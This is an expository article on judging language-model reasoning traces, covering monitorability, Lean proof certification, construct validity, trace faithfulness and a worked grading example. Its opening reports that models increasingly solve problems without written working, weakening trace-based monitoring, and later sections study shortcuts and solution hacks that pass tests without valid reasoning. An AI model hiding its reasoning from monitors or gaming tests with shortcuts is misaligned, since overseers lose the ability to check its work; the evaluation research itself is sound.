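A trace is a poorer guide to how a model found an answer if the model could have found it without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested how much models can do without writing out steps. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

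One of the tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that researchers estimated would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that reasoning without written working improves as base models get better at predicting text, so this ability may well keep growing.

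A valid trace on a problem within that range still shows that the model can write a sound argument, but it is weaker evidence that the argument led to the answer. On longer problems, the trace is more likely to have contributed to the answer, as it did in the iGSM experiments.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules of the system. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, and no answer key affects the result.

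Checking proofs by computer is useful in mathematics because no researcher can personally check every result (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). In *Lean* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, adds that users can export proofs and check them independently, so they don't have to trust a single program. He gives the example of Alexeev and Mixon, who solved a $1,000 prize problem of Paul Erdős and had ChatGPT write the proof in Lean.

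In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete Lean proof of the result, with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. Lean's kernel has checked every step, so nobody has to judge whether ChatGPT's steps look convincing.

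People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem involving subtraction may therefore differ from the one its author had in mind, and Lean will certify the theorem as written. A proof can also rely on an extra axiom or contain "sorry", which stands in for a missing part. Lean can list everything a proof depends on without proof, so these problems are easier to check for than a mistake in the statement's meaning.

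The certificate also doesn't show how the proof was found. The model may have adapted a known argument, tried thousands of dead ends, or depended on a person to choose each direction, and the kernel would accept the same proof in every case. A trace full of false claims can still end in a correct proof. A Lean proof is therefore conclusive evidence that the argument is valid, but it isn't evidence that the model's trace was valid or faithful, or that the model could prove another theorem without help.

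A proof can also settle a question without teaching anyone much. One reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) imagined a solution to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, that was just a very long string of characters that Lean could check, with nothing very surprising in it.

The main obstacle to grading the steps in ordinary benchmark traces is translating them into formal logic. LogicGraph's grading system, which translated each step this way, was reliable on short deductions from stated premises. But a physics solution that neglects friction or rounds a constant relies on judgements that are much harder to formalise, and a mistranslation could make a bad step pass or a good one fail.

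## What an evaluator may infer from a mismatch

Even after an evaluator has graded both the answers and the traces, a result usually fits several explanations, such as a sound method, a shortcut or a fault in the test. The result favours one explanation over another only if it would be more likely under that explanation.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a model has learned either the intended rule or a shortcut, and an evaluator thinks the two are equally likely. The model passes the test if it reaches a certain score. A model with the intended rule would pass with probability 0.9, and one with the shortcut would pass with probability 0.8. (These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative.) If the model passes, the probability that it has the intended rule is

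0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

The pass should hardly change the evaluator's opinion, because a model with the shortcut would probably have passed too. Now suppose the evaluator changes the problems so that the shortcut usually gives wrong answers, which cuts its chance of passing to 0.2. A pass then raises the probability of the intended rule to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, which gives 1.125 for the first test and 4.5 for the second. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. An evaluator who started with a 20% belief in the intended rule (odds of 1 to 4) would reach 53% after a pass on the changed test. Evaluators who start with different beliefs can therefore reasonably disagree after seeing the same result.

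A failure on the changed test lowers the probability that the model uses the intended rule to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. But if the changes also make the problems harder, so that a model using the intended rule passes only half the time, a failure lowers that probability only to 38%. So it mattered that the Alice problems kept the arithmetic trivial.

The calculation covers only the explanations the evaluator has thought of, and a different shortcut might also pass the changed test.

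### Construct validity

A test that is easy to pass with a shortcut has low construct validity, meaning it poorly measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as openness directly, so they infer them from answers to questions. Practice can also spoil a test. Fodor notes that coaching raises people's scores on parts of an IQ test but makes those scores worse predictors of how they do on other tasks.

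*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how benchmark makers deal with this problem. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
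| Uses exact matching for at least some scoring | 81.3% |
| Uses exact matching only | 40.7% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Even when papers defined the ability, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

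Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability being tested, separate it from other skills, choose representative items, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test measures that ability. They note, for example, that AIME problems come from an exam without calculators, so they use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them may not predict how it does with larger numbers.

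Bean and colleagues also apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Its creators wanted to test informal reasoning and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would matter less. Bean and colleagues suggest having the scoring program do the arithmetic, so that a model could answer the problem about the broken cups with "12 × 8 − 5" and the program would work out 91. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that anyone who reads its scores as a measure of logical reasoning needs to explain the connection.

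They write that the process behind an answer is often as important as the answer, but the error analysis they recommend covers only failures. Because no item on their checklist requires reading the steps behind correct answers, a benchmark could meet every item and still give full credit for invalid solutions.

### What correlations between tests can show

Comparing scores across many tests is another way to assess construct validity. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (convergent validity). Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If they don't, the two benchmarks may just measure how good a model is at benchmarks in general.

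*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. The correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64, but it was 0.93 for two tasks that involve recalling the attributes of listed objects and 0.11 for a sports task and a puzzle about liars. Part of the correlation reflects model size, since the average fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters.

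Factor analysis looks for a few hidden abilities that could account for all the scores. The standard version produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. This factor tended to increase with model size, so it may partly reflect size rather than an ability. In Kearns's own model, size can influence the abilities, and the abilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve. That model produced two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%.

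Kearns presents this as a benefit of separating size from ability. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no term for size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the curve. Kearns's model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than an earlier method did for 12 of the 19, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

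The method has a more basic limit as evidence of reasoning, because two tests that allow the same shortcut will also correlate. A strong correlation shows that the tests measure something in common, but not what it is. These scores came from multiple-choice questions on which the evaluation program selected the option the model assigned the highest probability, so there were no reasoning traces to check.

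### Having an ability and showing it

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion, because the two don't always match. A student who knows the subject may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't assume that a model knows things as people do.

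They argue that researchers readily question whether a model's success shows competence, but are too quick to treat a failure as proof that the model lacks it. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail.

One possible cause of a mismatch is an extra demand in the task. For example, researchers can test grammar by asking a model which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test, because a model can favour the grammatical sentence without being good at answering questions about grammar.

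Too little computation can also lead a model to the wrong answer. One experimental model repeatedly refines its internal state before it answers. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds its top choice was "jars", but after more rounds it was "glow sticks", the right answer.

Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition can learn a general method while memorised answers still interfere with it, so their test scores improve only once the memorised answers fade.

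These explanations could excuse any failure, so an evaluator should test them by removing the suspected obstacle and changing nothing else. For example, Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison on complex nested sentences in which people outperformed language models, but the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

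It isn't always clear whether a difficulty is a distraction from the ability being tested or part of it. Models do worse on letter analogies when researchers scramble the alphabet. Critics see this as a failure of analogical reasoning, while defenders reply that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without a programming tool. Both could be right, because counting is a distraction if the test is meant to isolate analogy but belongs in the test if the user wants a model that can solve such puzzles.

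A model can also pass a test without the ability being tested, helped by leaked items, answer options that are easy to eliminate or hints in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that passing or failing one test doesn't prove whether a model has a capacity. An unusual method doesn't prove that an ability is missing either. Fodor points out that on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, models did about as well on the most difficult questions as on the easier ones, and suggests that they may rely on superficial rules. This pattern is evidence that models work differently from people, but whether their method is superficial depends on how well it works on new questions.

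A person who wants to rely on a model also needs it to show its ability consistently, which even the best models didn't do on Humanity's First Exam.

### Three views about traces

Researchers disagree about how much attention evaluators should pay to traces, partly because they want to answer different questions.

Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to grade traces. Accuracy is little help in finding what went wrong, and outsiders usually can't inspect the internal states of leading models, so the trace is the only intermediate work they can check. A wrong step can also do harm when the answer is right, for instance if a student learns from it or an agent acts on it. This is a strong case if the question is whether a model can produce a sound argument.

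Some researchers answer the objection that traces may be unfaithful by saying that faithfulness should be measured and improved. Their test is to alter a step in a trace and check whether the answer changes as expected. If an evaluator alters one step in each of 50 traces and the answer changes as expected in 35, the rate is 70%. A low rate is hard to interpret, because a model that notices the planted error and corrects it will also keep its original answer.

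For many uses, such as finding a route through a maze, a user can check the answer without reading the model's reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues argue in *Position* that trust in a solution should come from verifying the solution itself. That is the right approach for deciding whether to use a particular output when a reliable check exists. It helps less with a question of fact or a physics problem that nobody has solved yet. Verifying outputs also doesn't show how the model will do on a different kind of problem, which is what people usually want to learn from a benchmark.

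Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that traces are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Besides the maze experiments with swapped traces, they cite a model trained on complicated mazes that failed on grids with no walls. It often wrote extremely long traces for these trivial problems, so a trace's length was a poor guide to the problem's difficulty. In another experiment, people who saw traces or summaries of them trusted the model's answers more, whether or not the answers were right.

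Much of the direct evidence comes from small or specially trained models, and the iGSM experiments showed that relevant steps can matter a great deal on long problems. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a readable trace describes the model's computation, but it doesn't show that traces are generally irrelevant to answers. The result about trust doesn't depend on whether traces affect answers, since it concerns their effect on readers.

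The views conflict more directly over training. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that developers could train traces only to improve answers, even if people could no longer read them. Nwadike and colleagues want training to make traces more faithful. If developers took the first approach, evaluators would lose much of their ability to check whether a model's arguments are sound.

### How the definition changes the rate

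The share of correct answers with bad reasoning depends heavily on what counts as bad. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 24 of 154 correct physics answers (16%) included a false step in the reasoning, but only two (1.3%) lacked a valid argument. Ren and colleagues found that 5.2% of the correct physics answers from three strong models were solution hacks.

These figures measure different things. The first study counts any false claim, including one that the model later repairs, but not a plausible claim that lacks a proof. Ren and colleagues count solutions in which a shortcut replaced the derivation, even if everything in the solution is true. If a problem asks for the derivation of a formula, a model that correctly recalls the formula instead has used a shortcut without making a false claim. If the model derives the formula but then makes a mistake in a side remark, only the first study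 would count the error. This difference matters in practice because recalled or guessed formulas made up 66% of the physics hacks. Many of those formulas were wrong, which helps to explain why few hacks led to correct answers.

One lucky answer in the first study came from neither a shortcut nor a harmless slip. The question was about a violin with a mute on its bridge, and part of it asked whether a certain quantity goes up or down. The model took the quantity to be the amplitude, argued that it falls, and answered "down". The correct quantity was the resonance frequency, which also falls because the mute adds mass. The model had misread the question, but a panel looking for guesses or searches might not flag the mistake.

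The problems and grading methods also differed. Unlike Yeadon and colleagues, Ren and colleagues included competition problems, and they relied on a panel of models that had caught only 58% of the physics hacks that experts had identified. Two of the three models were the same in both studies, so the choice of models probably explains less of the gap.

Other benchmarks treat errors in a trace differently. The graders of *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, forgive an error that the model explicitly corrects but not an unresolved contradiction in a required argument. Under that rule, up to eight of the 24 flawed physics traces might no longer count as flawed, which would lower the rate from 16% to about 10%. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, scores answers and derivations separately. Each step in a derivation earns 1 if it is correct, 0.5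 if it has the right idea but a local slip, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. A ten-step solution with one slip would average 95%, but its trace would be invalid under a strict definition.

An evaluator should therefore state the definition next to the rate, and preferably give the rate under both a strict and a lenient definition.

### What to check in each of the four cases

It makes sense to look for faults in the test first, since they are usually easy to find and can make further analysis pointless. When a model's answer differs from the reference solution, *PHYRD* checks both against the question before blaming the model. One question could be read as asking for derivatives with respect to either N or its logarithm. *PHYRD* accepted either reading as long as the response stated its choice and kept to it, and it applies such decisions to every model.

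| Case | Checks, in order | What to report beside accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace, wrong answer | Answer extraction; the key; the declared answer against the last step; errors the grader missed | The number due to each cause, and accuracy after corrections |
| Invalid trace, correct answer | The key; whether the argument works without the faulty step; repeated runs; changed versions | The share with any error, and the share with no valid argument |
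| Invalid trace, wrong answer | Output limit and ambiguity; the first wrong step; the effect of length; agreement with a shortcut's answer | The kinds of first error, and accuracy by length |
| Valid trace, correct answer | A second grading of a sample; leaked items; changed versions; altered steps | Accuracy on new and changed versions |

When a trace is valid but the answer is wrong, the last check takes the most work, because someone has to compare every premise with the question. If they find an error, the response belongs in another case.

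When a correct answer has an invalid trace, the evaluator should first delete the faulty step and check whether the remaining steps still prove the answer. If they do, the mismatch needs no further explanation. If they don't, repeated runs can help identify a lucky guess, which will often fail on the next try. A shortcut or a memorised answer will keep succeeding until the problem changes. New numbers can expose a memorised answer, but exposing a shortcut requires a change that makes the shortcut give a wrong answer.

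When a wrong answer follows an invalid trace, an evaluator needs to look for patterns, such as errors that become more common with length or that match the answers a shortcut would produce. Giving the model a correct intermediate result can also help show whether it could have finished the problem.

Evaluators are most likely to skip valid traces with correct answers, since nothing seems wrong with them. But a grader may have missed errors, and a model can write a valid derivation of an answer it remembered. Testing the model on changed versions of the problem is usually the most informative check, because it shows whether the success carries over to other problems. Altering steps in the trace is useful if the evaluator also wants to know whether the answer depends on the trace.

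The report should always state the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools available and the output limit. Nwadike and colleagues also suggest measuring accuracy under several output limits. A model might score 30% with 1,000 tokens, 50% with 2,000 and 70% with 4,000. They average these scores, which gives 50% here, but the average depends on which limits the evaluator chose, so the separate scores are more useful.

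### An invented example

Suppose a model attempts 200 arithmetic word problems and gets 140 right. A judge model grades the reasoning traces without seeing the answer key, and the evaluator then goes through the checks.

| | First grading | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace, correct answer | 104 | 116 |
| Valid trace, wrong answer | 16 | 2 |
| Invalid trace, correct answer | 36 | 34 |
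| Invalid trace, wrong answer | 44 | 48 |
| Final-answer accuracy | 70% | 75% |

Of the 16 answers marked wrong despite apparently valid traces, eight were correct. The parser had extracted the wrong number from five, and the answer key was wrong for three. In six more, the judge had missed an error in the trace, usually a misread premise. The model worked out the right result but stated a different one in only two cases.

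Of the 36 answers scored correct despite invalid traces, two were wrong but matched an incorrect answer key. Of the other 34 traces, 14 contained a sound argument and a mistake that didn't affect it. The remaining 20 contained no valid argument for the answer.

Six of the 44 wrong answers with invalid traces came from responses that had reached the output limit. With a higher limit, four of those six responses ended in a correct answer with a valid trace.

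The judge's six missed errors suggest that it also missed some in the 104 correct-answer traces it passed. An expert rereads 26 of these and finds an error in one. That suggests about four flawed traces in the whole group, but with such a small sample the number could be as high as 20. The table leaves this group uncorrected, so the evaluator should report this uncertainty alongside the table.

The evaluator next suspects that the model is using the keyword rule, which is to add when a problem contains "more" and subtract when it contains "left". To test this, the evaluator rewrites the 20 problems whose answers had no valid argument, so that the rule gives a wrong answer. The model gives the keyword rule's answer to 12 of them, the right answer to five and some other number to three. On rewritten versions of 40 problems from the top row of the table, it gives the keyword rule's answer once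 and the right answer 36 times.

Suppose a model using the keyword rule would give that rule's answer 80% of the time, and a model using the intended rule would give it 5% of the time. If the two rules were equally likely beforehand, one such answer raises the probability that the model used the keyword rule to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. So the model probably used the keyword rule on most of those 12 problems, but the results on the other 40 are strong evidence that it doesn't use that rule on every problem.

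The evaluator can now report that the model answered 75% of the problems correctly, with a standard error of about 3 points, and gave a sound argument for a correct answer on 65% (130 of 200). Among the correct answers, 23% had an error in the trace and 13% had no valid argument. Someone who can check each answer may care most about the 75%, while a teacher who wants worked solutions for students should look at the 65%. The results support a claim about word problems of this kind and length, but a claim about reasoning in general would need tests on other kinds of problems.
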